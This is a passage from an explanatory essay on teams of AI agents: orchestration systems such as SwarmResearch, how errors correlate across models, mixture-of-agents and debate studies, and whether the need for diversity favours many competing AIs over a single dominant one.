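1. A central agent, called the Shepherd, chooses a starting program for each new worker. This can be the original program, an earlier worker's program or a combination of several.
2. The worker gets its own branch, a separate version of the code that other workers don't change.
3. "Explorer" workers begin with an empty context, so earlier attempts have less influence on them. "Optimizer" workers inherit the full history of the agent whose program they are refining.
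4. When a worker finishes, it sends the Shepherd a summary and leaves a short record on its branch. Later workers on that branch can read the record, but workers elsewhere can't.
5. The Shepherd uses all the summaries to decide where to send the next workers.

A central controller can preserve or remove variety in a population of agents. The Shepherd may tell workers which ideas others have already tried, but not which idea to try next. Without that rule, the whole population could get stuck on the ideas the Shepherd favours. Early versions of the Shepherd behaved almost greedily, keeping a few approaches open at first and then sending more and more workers to the leading one. Virk and colleagues had to write detailed instructions against this, and even then the Shepherd was poor at planning a varied search.

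SwarmResearch scored higher than CORAL on ten of 15 tasks in mathematics, computer systems and programming contests, scored lower on three and tied on two. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.6 and had a budget of $50 per task. If we count three tiny differences as ties, SwarmResearch won eight and lost two. It also beat EvoX, an evolutionary system, on 12 tasks, but EvoX cost less than half as much per task.

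SwarmResearch made larger changes to its programs than CORAL did, changing 3.2 times as many lines per attempt on the typical task. On the signal-processing task, a typical SwarmResearch attempt used a new type of algorithm, while a typical CORAL attempt adjusted part of the existing one. On the two tasks that CORAL clearly won, steadily refining a good approach seems to have worked well.

Each system ran only once per task. Virk and colleagues explain that one round of the experiment cost about $1,700 and that some methods might need more than five runs for a stable average. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about 11% of the time, so the comparison suggests but doesn't establish that SwarmResearch is better.

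CORAL also did worse in this test than in its developers' own. Qu and colleagues reported that a single CORAL agent averaged 0.8229 on the signal task, using the same Claude model. In the new experiment, four CORAL agents scored 0.7403 and SwarmResearch scored 0.7970. The original single agent also beat SwarmResearch on two of the computer-systems tasks. The budgets and set-ups differed, so this doesn't prove that one agent is better, but it does show that differences between experiments can be larger than the supposed advantage of a team.

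A longer case study directly compares two teams, CORAL and SwarmResearch, with a single agent. The task was to speed up a language model with *speculative decoding*, in which a smaller model drafts several words ahead and the larger one checks them. After about 12 hours, the single agent's program was 1.80 times as fast as ordinary decoding, CORAL's was 2.26 times as fast, and SwarmResearch's was 4.58 times as fast. Both teams' programs were less accurate, at 58.4% for CORAL and 60.6% for SwarmResearch, compared with 65.8% for the single agent's.

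SwarmResearch had also spent about 11 hours analysing the problem beforehand, so the comparison wasn't equal in time. Its biggest improvement came from the 23rd worker to finish. Other workers had put a lot of effort into refining earlier approaches, but this one went back to the original program and tried processing several questions at once. A greedy search would have stayed with the leading approach. Existing software already uses this technique, though, and Virk and colleagues say that the ideas they couldn't find in earlier research performed poorly.

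### Many short searches or a few long ones

A fixed number of steps can be divided among many agents that take a few each or a few agents that take many. Virk and colleagues tested this trade-off with 60 steps in total, where a step meant writing or editing one program and testing it. They tried 5 agents for 12 steps each, 10 for 6, 15 for 4, 20 for 3 and 30 for 2. The agents could see one another's work after each round. Virk and colleagues then let a central agent decide how to use the same 60 steps. It could choose only which program each new worker started from, and workers saw nothing from other branches.

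| Task | Better | Best fixed arrangement | Its score | Score with a central agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third autocorrelation inequality | lower | 5 agents × 12 steps | 1.4649 | 1.4652 |
| Signal processing | higher | 15 × 4 | 0.6369 | 0.6787 |
| Circle packing | higher | 20 × 3 | 2.244 | 2.294 |
| Data transfer between clouds | lower | 10 × 6 | 714.3 | 672.3 |
| Transaction scheduling | higher | 20 × 3 | 3,775 | 4,049 |

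All the scores are averages of three runs. On four of the five tasks, the best fixed arrangement had more agents than steps per agent. Agents in long runs refined the approaches they had and missed better ones. But 30 agents with two steps each was never the best arrangement, presumably because good approaches also need some refinement.

The test did not include the most relevant case, one agent taking all 60 steps. Its results support having more than five short lines of search on most of these tasks, but they don't show how a single agent with a good archive would compare.

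The central agent beat the best fixed arrangement on four tasks and almost matched it on the fifth. The comparison favored the fixed arrangements, because Virk and colleagues picked the best one for each task after seeing the results. The central agent could start with a wide search and then spend more steps on whatever looked promising. It was also a stronger model than the workers (Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of MiniMax-M2.5), which may have helped even though it couldn't suggest ideas.

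### Ten thousand agents and no control

The largest team so far worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly in three dimensions can develop a point where its speed becomes infinite. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can, and a computer has checked the proof.

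According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the company assigned groups of agents, which varied in size, to different versions of the problem. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and found that solutions to these equations can also break down. The company then assigned about 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes, and they had a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. In total, the agents sent one another almost five million messages. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates that the computing cost several million dollars.

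If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century without a break. A team of this size saves time if the work can be divided. But OpenAI didn't report a comparison run with fewer agents, or with the same number working separately. We can't tell whether the proof needed 10,000 agents or 100 would have found it in the same week.

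The method also came partly from outside the team. Most mathematicians working on the problem had been using computer simulations to look for a breakdown. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows, layer by layer, into one that breaks down. Their construction needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, which the prize rules didn't allow, so the remaining step was to make the force smooth. Their work made the proof possible, and like du Toit, they had departed from their field's main method.

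OpenAI also had reason to believe the problem was within reach. It started work after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had solved one of the Millennium problems. They had instead solved related problems, including the Euler problem, with the help of models from several companies. OpenAI accepts that they were first on Euler. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI benefited from work Buckmaster and Alpöge had done using OpenAI's models. Any such help would make the proof weaker evidence of what 10,000 agents can discover by themselves.

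Two months later, a single mathematician, Alpöge, guided Claude to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge may have had many copies of Claude working at once, so we can't count the proof as a success for a single agent without knowing how many there were. The two problems also differed in what earlier mathematicians had already worked out, and the models were different. OpenAI's October release is a better reason to doubt that hard problems always need large teams, because single agents produced almost all of it.

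### Where the variety came from

Each of these projects had one owner, and none needed a mixture of models to get variety among its workers. Wen and colleagues used nine copies of Claude. Each CORAL team ran on a single model, as did SwarmResearch's workers, and OpenAI's agents searched for the proof with one internal model. The workers differed because they had separate contexts and, usually, different assigned starting points. Wen and colleagues assigned the starting points in their experiment, the Shepherd assigned them in SwarmResearch, and OpenAI gave its groups different versions of the problem, but CORAL's agents chose their own directions.

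Wen and colleagues found in early trials that their agents, though working separately, did best when every workspace held a complete copy of the team's findings, which they could browse freely. This seems to conflict with Virk and colleagues' warning about shared memory. A likely explanation is that Wen and colleagues' agents had different directions to begin with, so each could combine the others' findings with its own work. Agents that all start in the same place have less to combine. Nobody has tested this by varying both the directions and the amount of sharing in one experiment.

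Ai and colleagues tested the starting directions separately. In EvoTrias, a language model first writes several different directions, and each one begins its own line of search. A central program then selects an earlier solution for each new worker to start from and notes for it to read. The worker gets a fresh context, writes one solution and stops. Each run allowed 50 attempts.

| Starting directions | Circle packing | Signal processing |
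|---|---|---|
| One | 2.5969 | 0.6763 |
| Two | 2.6310 | 0.7167 |
| Four | 2.6348 | 0.7329 |

These results are averages of three runs. Going from one direction to two made more difference than going from two to four. The results with one direction also varied much more from run to run, because a search that started badly had no other direction to fall back on. A model wrote the directions, so a varied start doesn't always depend on people, but the directions were limited to approaches that one model would think of.

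Central control helped as well. Ai and colleagues changed the usual arrangement so that the agent writing each solution also read the full history and chose what to build on. With the same model and number of attempts, the score fell from 0.760 to 0.639 on signal processing and from 2.6340 to 2.6253 on circle packing. The agents also used 19% to 28% more tokens because they had to reread a growing history. This supports Virk and colleagues' view that a worker should see only part of what the whole team knows, although the evidence comes from the developers of a system designed on that principle.

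Finally, Ai and colleagues changed how many workers ran at the same time, while keeping four directions and 50 attempts. On the signal task, four workers finished in about a quarter of the time one took and scored less than 0.009 lower. Eight were faster still, but their scores fell by 0.031 because each worker started before it could learn from the others' latest results. The slowest version ran only one agent at a time, and its score did not suffer, because it still had four directions to follow and a fresh context for every attempt.

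## How different from one another are copies of the same model?

Suppose a company runs many copies of one model on a problem, and a checker recognizes any correct answer. With probability c, the problem lies in a blind spot that all the copies share, and every copy fails. Otherwise, each try fails independently with probability q. The chance that all n tries fail is

c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

If c is 0.2 and q is 0.9, a single try fails 92% of the time. Fifty tries all fail with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.204. Running more copies can't bring this below 0.2.

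A second model can lower the floor if its blind spots differ from the first model's. In this table, each model has a c of 0.2, and the company always pays for 50 tries.

| Who makes the 50 tries | Chance that every try fails |
|---|---|
| One model | 20.4% |
| Two equally good models with unrelated blind spots | 6.6% |
| Two equally good models that share three-quarters of their blind spots | 16.1% |
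| The original model and a weaker one (q = 0.99) with unrelated blind spots | 21.2% |

Difference alone isn't enough. In the last row, the weaker model succeeds so rarely that the company would do slightly better by giving all 50 tries to the stronger one.

Real blind spots are less clear-cut than this. A model might solve a certain problem once in a million tries, so the problem is a blind spot for a company that can afford only fifty. Different instructions or notes may also help some copies solve a problem that the others can't. For example, the nine copies of Claude concentrated on a few kinds of idea until researchers gave them different starting directions.

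The formula also depends on the checker. If the copies have to vote, one correct answer among fifty is usually lost. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) shows that when more than half the votes must be correct, the floor is the share of problems that a copy gets wrong more than half the time, with problems it gets wrong exactly half the time counted as half. A vote can do better than this if the wrong answers all differ, but copies of one model often make the same mistake.

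### How often models share mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on many right answers.

| Collection of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
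|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues accounted for company and design. A team that buys models from several companies may therefore get less variety than the different names suggest.

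Part of this agreement may come from the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will tend to give the right answer and be marked as making the same error. Both collections use questions from the MMLU family of tests, and other researchers have corrected mistakes in MMLU. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison of 23 models, also found a weaker pattern, in which the more accurate models tended to get the same questions right but their errors were only weakly correlated.

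Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market and got results similar to the formula's. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor match for the job, so this figure measures how much the models agree rather than how often they make the same mistake.

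How often every model fails matters more for discovery. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, or about 1.3%. These questions had ten options, so if 37 models guessed independently, at least one would be right 98% of the time. Something must therefore have drawn the models away from the official answer on most of the 160 questions.

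*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5% right and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A perfect checker could have recovered the correct answers that the vote discarded, although some of the rare ones were probably guesses.

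### A river, over and over

A request such as "write a metaphor about time" has no correct answer, so researchers can measure only how similar the responses are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. Responses with nearly the same meaning score close to 1.

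A model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and request. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote identical mottos for a social media page, though both came from the Qwen family.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported scores between 0.1 and 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests, but only as a reference for the scale. Two descriptions of a phone case will score higher than that even if they express different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs from the original study did so two to three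 times as often, so sharing a request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected human responses to the same requests, so we don't know how much more alike the models are than people.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, and the rest were mostly rare comparisons, such as a glacier or a calligrapher. Of the twelve topics they tested, "time" was one of those with the least varied responses. Changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied.

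Average similarity is a poor guide to c, because a search may need only one unusual response. Among responses that offered a single metaphor, 85% used a river. If each were an independent draw from that pool, ten responses would all use a river about 20% of the time, but fifty almost never would. Such repetition wastes tries without making any response unreachable. But Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether each model can produce the rare comparisons, and much of the variety came from five models that offered several metaphors at once. Copies of a single model might therefore have a much narrower range than the whole pool.

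### Does training narrow what a model can find?

Developers improve a model's reasoning with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This could lower q on problems the model can already solve, but it could also raise c by making rare approaches very unlikely.

For example, suppose an untrained model has c = 0.1 and q = 0.95, and training changes these to c = 0.2 and q = 0.5. On a single try, the trained model fails 60% of the time and the untrained one 95.5%. But with 43 or more tries, the untrained model is more likely to find an answer.

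Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossover in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. On mathematics, programming and questions about images, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one try, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model's pass@128 was about 9 percentage points higher before reinforcement learning than after it.

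A model can reach a correct final number through faulty reasoning, so the team read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On one set, the untrained model got 25 problems right at least once, and 24 of those had at least one sound solution. The trained model also got 25 right, 23 of them with at least one sound solution. Lucky guesses therefore don't seem to explain the result. Six training algorithms produced similar results. By contrast, *distillation*, which trains a model on answers from a different, stronger model, could add new ways of reasoning.

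Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training methods of the time and suggest that longer training and better exploration might do more. A model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, because they all receive the same reward of zero. A curriculum is meant to avoid this by starting with problems the model can sometimes solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this kind of training can take a model beyond what it could originally do.

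Pass@k may also underestimate what a trained model can reach in a longer search, because every attempt starts from scratch. On one task in the TTT-Discover experiments, training helped far more when attempts could build on earlier solutions.

As of 2026 the dispute is unsettled, partly because "beyond the original model" has no fixed meaning. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program that picks words at random would eventually write a correct solution. It is more useful to ask which model finds more with a realistic amount of computation, and the answer can change with the number of tries and whether they build on one another.

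### When mixing models pays

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported results from a method in which several models answer a question and another model combines their answers. A team of freely available models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. This showed that a team could beat a strong single model, but not that its members had to be different from one another.

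Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested that by replacing the answers from six different models with six answers from the best of them. The same model combined the answers in both cases. The score was 59.1% with six models and 65.7% with one. Across more than 200 further experiments, both quality and variety helped, but quality mattered more. Adding a weaker model for variety often lowered the result, as the weaker partner did in the table at the start of this section.

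Li and colleagues also tried three specialists, in general knowledge, programming and mathematics. Six answers from the right specialist beat all 13 mixtures on each subject, though this assumes someone knows which specialist to use. They then combined the subjects into one task, which should have favoured a mixture. Only two mixtures beat the single-model method, by 0.17% and 0.35%.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They tested teams of up to 16 agents on seven sets of questions, using three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In some teams, the agents had different personas, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. The table shows the results when the agents voted.

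| What differs between the agents | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy with any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 65.5% |
| Personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Two agents that differed in both ways matched 16 identical ones, but the figures for identical agents are averages over the three models. If three models scored 50%, 60% and 70%, a mixed team that scored 65% would beat their average but score below the best one. The table therefore shows that mixing is better than choosing one of these models at random, but not that it is better than using the best one.

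Yang and colleagues also estimated how many distinct lines of reasoning each team had. Their measure, K*, is 1 when all the agents write essentially the same thing and n when n agents write completely unrelated things. On one set of science questions, personas made the answers sound more different than using different models did, but improved accuracy less. Personas raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 and accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Using different models raised K* only to 1.25 but accuracy by 2.5 points.

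Marjanović and colleagues did compare mixed teams with their best member. They used 23 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, on three sets of hard science questions. They tried eight ways of choosing a team, such as picking the most accurate models or the ones whose errors differed most. They also tried three ways of getting one answer from the team:

- a program sends each question to the model it expects to do best;
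- the models vote;
- another model judges the answers.

Larger mixed teams nearly always did worse than their best member. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest test, only teams from a single family of models regularly did at least as well as their best member, and even they seldom did much better. As teams grew, the share of questions that at least one member could answer kept rising, but the teams failed to pick out the correct answers that the extra models supplied.

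The best model answered 29.4% of the exam's questions correctly on a single try. Repeated tries by one model raised the best score to 32.2% with a vote among five answers and to 36.5% with a judge.

These studies suggest that mixing models helps when they are about equally good, they make different mistakes, and there is a way to recognize a correct answer. Formal proof search meets the last condition because a computer can check every attempt. Mixed teams might therefore do better at finding such proofs than at answering these science questions. To test this, researchers would have to give a mixed team and its best member the same number of tries and the same checker.

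### Equal budgets on questions with known answers

A team of copies often gets to think for longer than a single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that this extra thinking explains many of the reported advantages of teams.

Their theoretical argument is short. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, including its own earlier reasoning, and M the messages that a team passes on. The agents write M using C, so M can't reveal anything about Y that C doesn't. In symbols,

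I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that sees C could also write the same messages itself and answer from them exactly as the team would. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore no higher than the team's.

This argument resembles the earlier one that a single program can imitate a population, and it has similar limits. It assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of all the information it is given, but real models miss information in long texts. It also doesn't apply when team members have information that the single agent lacks, such as the results of separate experiments.

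Tran and Kiela tested the idea with questions that require several linked facts. They used four models and gave each arrangement the same limit on *thinking tokens*, the text a model writes while reasoning. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps and agents worked through them in turn. In the debate, two agents answered and then criticized each other. In the ensemble, several agents answered separately and a judge chose among their answers. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

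| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

A budget of 100 tokens was too small for useful reasoning in any of the arrangements. At 1,000, the single agent led clearly. At 10,000, its lead over the debate and the ensemble had almost disappeared, so the results suggest a near tie at large budgets.

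The limits were also imperfect, because the single agent usually used fewer tokens than the teams and the Gemini models did not reliably use the requested amount of thinking. A single Gemini agent often scored higher when the prompt encouraged it to think more.

The theory predicts that teams will be more competitive if the single agent can't use its context well. To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to one model. The sequential team overtook the single agent when they replaced 70% of the text with random words or masked 70% of it, but not when they deleted text or added irrelevant sentences. Teams can also win if they spend more in total, which may be worthwhile for someone who cares more about the result than the cost.

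With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent and the sequential team failed on the same 714 of 1,175 questions, or 61%. If their failures had been unrelated, they would both have failed on about 48%. On those 714 questions, the correct answer hardly ever appeared in the reasoning of either one. Some questions are harder for any model, but reorganizing the same model left most of its failures in place.

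Long tasks are a more practical exception than damaged text. According to Anchan and Sen, a single agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up, while a team loses information whenever one agent writes a summary for the next. They tested this with one model on one task, which involved working through a ledger step by step. In the team, a fresh agent took over every five steps. After measuring the two effects separately, they predicted that the team would overtake the single agent at about 10 steps. The team did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, the only lengths they compared. In their account, the team benefits from starting with a fresh context, so a single agent that periodically cleared its context and kept a summary would benefit in the same way.

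*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) separates three explanations for a team's success: its agents talk to one another, make more attempts, or do more thinking. In one set of published results, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A vote among five agents' first answers, before they had read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time, but after the agents debated, the figure was 71.5%. The extra attempts raised the score by nearly eight percentage points, and the discussion then lowered it by about three.

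Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for the same pattern in nine studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a result for repeated answers without discussion. In 53 of these, the team did no better than the repeated answers, though in many of the 53 its lead over the single answer was small enough to be chance. Six of the nine studies set out to question the benefits of teams, so they aren't a representative sample of the research.

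In a new experiment in *PACE*, discussion made five copies of one 8-billion-parameter model more alike without making them more accurate. On multiple-choice questions, a three-round debate got 56.7% right and a vote among separate answers got 58.1% using a similar amount of compute, a difference that could be due to chance. After the debate, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

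Talking should help more when each agent has different evidence. In a second task, each of five agents saw only part of the information needed to choose among four options. Agents that debated chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 1% for agents that voted without talking. But random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and one agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. Because the agents rarely passed on everything they knew, this result from a small model is weak evidence about what better communicators could achieve.

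All these comparisons used questions whose answers people already knew, so they measured reasoning rather than discovery. Most of the tasks took one or a few short attempts. The comparisons therefore provide little evidence about searches in which agents work for days, run their own experiments or choose their own problems.

### A debate inside one model

A single model may provide some of the benefits of discussion. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the text that reasoning models write before they answer, comparing DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with similar models not trained to reason at length. Another model labelled the reasoning on 8,262 problems, and its labels agreed fairly well with a person's.

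The reasoning models' output often read like a conversation among several people, with questions and answers, changes of perspective, objections to earlier suggestions and reconciliation of opposing views. Kim, Lai and colleagues call this a "society of thought" and found it more common on harder problems. Question-and-answer exchanges were 34 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in that of its ordinary counterpart, after adjusting for length.

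That pattern could be a side effect of good reasoning, so they also ran two kinds of causal test. In one, they strengthened internal activity linked to expressions of surprise in conversation in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. This improved the model's accuracy and activated a wider range of internal features associated with different personalities and kinds of expertise. But surprise may simply prompt a model to recheck its work, and part of the improvement did come through habits such as checking and backtracking.

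In the other test, they trained two 3-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning, mainly on an arithmetic game. They rewarded only correct answers in the right format, yet conversational reasoning became more common. Models first trained on examples written as dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early in training.

These tests are good evidence that conversational reasoning helps some models find answers, but they don't show that the voices have different blind spots. All the voices come from one set of weights, and each can read everything the others have written, so a mistaken early assumption can mislead them all. Separate copies at least begin without seeing one another's mistakes.

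## Does the need for diversity favour many competing AIs over a single dominant one?

It is tempting to turn the case for diversity into a forecast about power. If one dominant AI would run out of new ideas, a world of many rivals should overtake it, or prevent it from becoming dominant in the first place. The argument has four steps:

1. Discovery needs diversity.
2. No single system or owner can hold enough diversity.
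3. Whoever discovers fastest gains the most power.
4. Takeoff will therefore be multipolar, with several independent actors holding advanced AI.

The first two steps of the argument are that discovery needs diversity and that a single owner can't supply it. "Diversity" has to mean the same thing in both, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both true. The experiments give the most support to keeping varied solutions and running separate lines of search, but one owner can do both, and one program can imitate any population whose rules it has. If "diversity" instead means independent owners, the second step is true by definition, but the first then claims that discovery needs independent owners, which none of the experiments with AI agents tested.

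The case for many competing AIs is more promising if diversity means diversity of goals. A single owner can run a million agents and still judge all their work by one standard, in which case a line of research the owner considers worthless gets no support.

### A society of minds can have one owner

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that powerful AI will be plural rather than a single vast mind that keeps improving itself. In their account, each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social group, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with group size. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then put social intelligence into institutions that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy this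 work helped to run.

Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue this sequence, with eight billion people working alongside hundreds of billions of agents and eventually trillions. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. Two of the group had also helped to study the debates inside reasoning models, and the group cites these debates as a sign that reasoning is social even within one mind.

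The history is good evidence that groups can do things their members can't. But it involves only a few cases, and nobody in them could copy a brain or make it run faster, as AI developers can with a model. It is also weak evidence about who will be in control. An agent that splits into a thousand copies still has one owner, and law and bureaucracy helped rulers govern more people from one centre. Evans and colleagues note that a corporation or a state can act as a single agent.

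Bostrom draws almost the opposite forecast from similar history. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, then to multinational organizations and regional alliances. If this trend towards larger units continues, it ends in a singleton. In 2005, Bostrom thought one was more likely than not to form eventually. The two forecasts are compatible, because a society of trillions of minds could have one authority at the top. A multipolar takeoff could also lead to a singleton later, for example through a treaty after a disastrous war.

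A singleton can exist without a ruler. Bostrom's definition covers a world in which all advanced societies share the same basic values, and one in which everyone follows a moral code that tells people to favour others who follow it. Once enough people have adopted such a code, it may be in everyone else's interest to join. Rival AI companies could therefore move towards a singleton without merging, if their systems came to share the same values. Models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes, so having several competing companies doesn't guarantee a diversity of ideas.

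### Can one owner keep rival ideas alive?

A single authority can pay for competing approaches. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project built plants for three ways of enriching uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium, because nobody knew which would work in time. But a single authority can also shut an approach down, as the Soviet government did in 1948 when it effectively banned modern genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's theories. Biologists elsewhere carried on, and within five years James Watson and Francis Crick had published the structure of DNA. If the Soviet government had ruled the whole world, no other country could have continued the work.

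Suppose a line of research takes ten years to succeed, and each year its owner has a 10% chance of closing it. It survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If three owners pursue it and decide independently, the chance that at least one lasts ten years is 1 − 0.65³, or about 72%. But if all three see the same disappointing results and judge them the same way, they will tend to give up together, and the chance falls back towards 35%. Competition can also close a line that one patient owner would have kept open, because a firm that has to make a profit within three years can't wait ten.

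A single owner could match the 72% by giving three teams separate budgets and promising not to interfere. A single dominant AI would have difficulty keeping that promise because, unlike a company's owner who signs a contract, it would not be subject to a court that could enforce it.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave another reason to doubt central direction in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his view that the main problem of an economy is how to use knowledge scattered among many people, which no central authority can collect. Prices solve this problem by passing on what matters. If a laboratory finds a new use for a rare metal, the price rises, and other users use less of it without knowing why. Research also depends on scattered knowledge. For example, a technician may know that an instrument malfunctions on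 humid days but never think to put this in a report.

AI might weaken this objection. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that digital agents can exchange far more information than people can, and that one coordinating agent could deal with every other agent without layers of managers. A planner who can read every technician's complete records needs prices less. But people and firms may still hide what they know, and some knowledge can be gained only by trying things.

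An owner can also set up a market internally. Qi and colleagues built one from weak agents, each of which had a narrow role, a single tool or a short limit on what it could write. All the agents in a market used the same model and differed only in their instructions. The market works like this:

1. At each step of a task, every agent decides whether it has something to contribute. Among those that do, the one with the highest bid acts.
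2. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward the task gives at that step.
3. After each task, every agent pays rent, and the system removes agents that have run out of money.
4. The system adds altered copies of the richest agents and corrected versions of the bankrupt ones.

Suppose a planner bids 2 and acts first, then an executor bids 5 and solves the problem for a reward of 10. The planner pays 2 to the house and receives 5 from the executor, for a profit of 3. The executor pays 5 and receives 10, for a profit of 5. The planner therefore profits from useful groundwork even though the reward goes to the executor.

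| Task | Comparison system | Market, average | Market, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 51.9% | 43.9% | 57.0% |
| Financial research | 45.0% | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Scientific research | 1.8% | 8.5% | 20.0% |

The comparison system is one unrestricted agent in the first two rows and a group of agents that improve by sharing experience in the third. Qi and colleagues say that the market beats stronger single agents, but in mathematics only its best run did so, and its average run did worse.

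The auctions also seem to have mattered less than the supply of new agents. In financial research, the average fell from 52.5% to 48.0% without auctions, but to 26.0% when the system stopped creating corrected versions of failed agents. The market also had almost the same average result as Virk and colleagues' centrally directed workers on what appears to be the same task, which concerned the cost of moving data between clouds. The two experiments weren't designed to be compared, but they give no sign that a market beats a good central director.

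*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which agents traded with one another to answer questions about news. The agents shared one small model but had different data and instructions. The market improved on a single small agent by 82% as much as a larger model did. Running the agents cost about a twentieth as much as running the larger model, or a tenth including the program that assessed their work.

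These experiments show that one owner can use prices to coordinate abilities spread across agents, but the owner still decides what earns a reward. Qi and colleagues set the rents and rewards themselves, and changing either one lowered the average in mathematics. Agents in an internal market can find unexpected ways to produce what the owner wants, but an agent working on something the owner considers worthless will go bankrupt. In an economy with many independent buyers, that agent can stay in business with only one customer who values its work.

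The economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument about cultures, under the name "cultural drift". Cultures can adapt as species do, but only if there are many of them and the less successful ones shrink or copy the others. If the world merges into one culture, a harmful custom can spread everywhere, and people have no other society to compare with to see the mistake. Bostrom describes how other states provide this check. When one state stagnates, others may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and foreign technology and examples may reach those who stay.

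However, this kind of selection favours societies that survive and grow, whether or not they discover anything. Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect evolutionary pressure to push in desirable directions, and lists the power to redirect it as an advantage of a singleton. A good singleton might also deliberately preserve a variety of societies. Selection also needs many varied competitors, so it may achieve little among three or four AI companies that train similar models on similar data.

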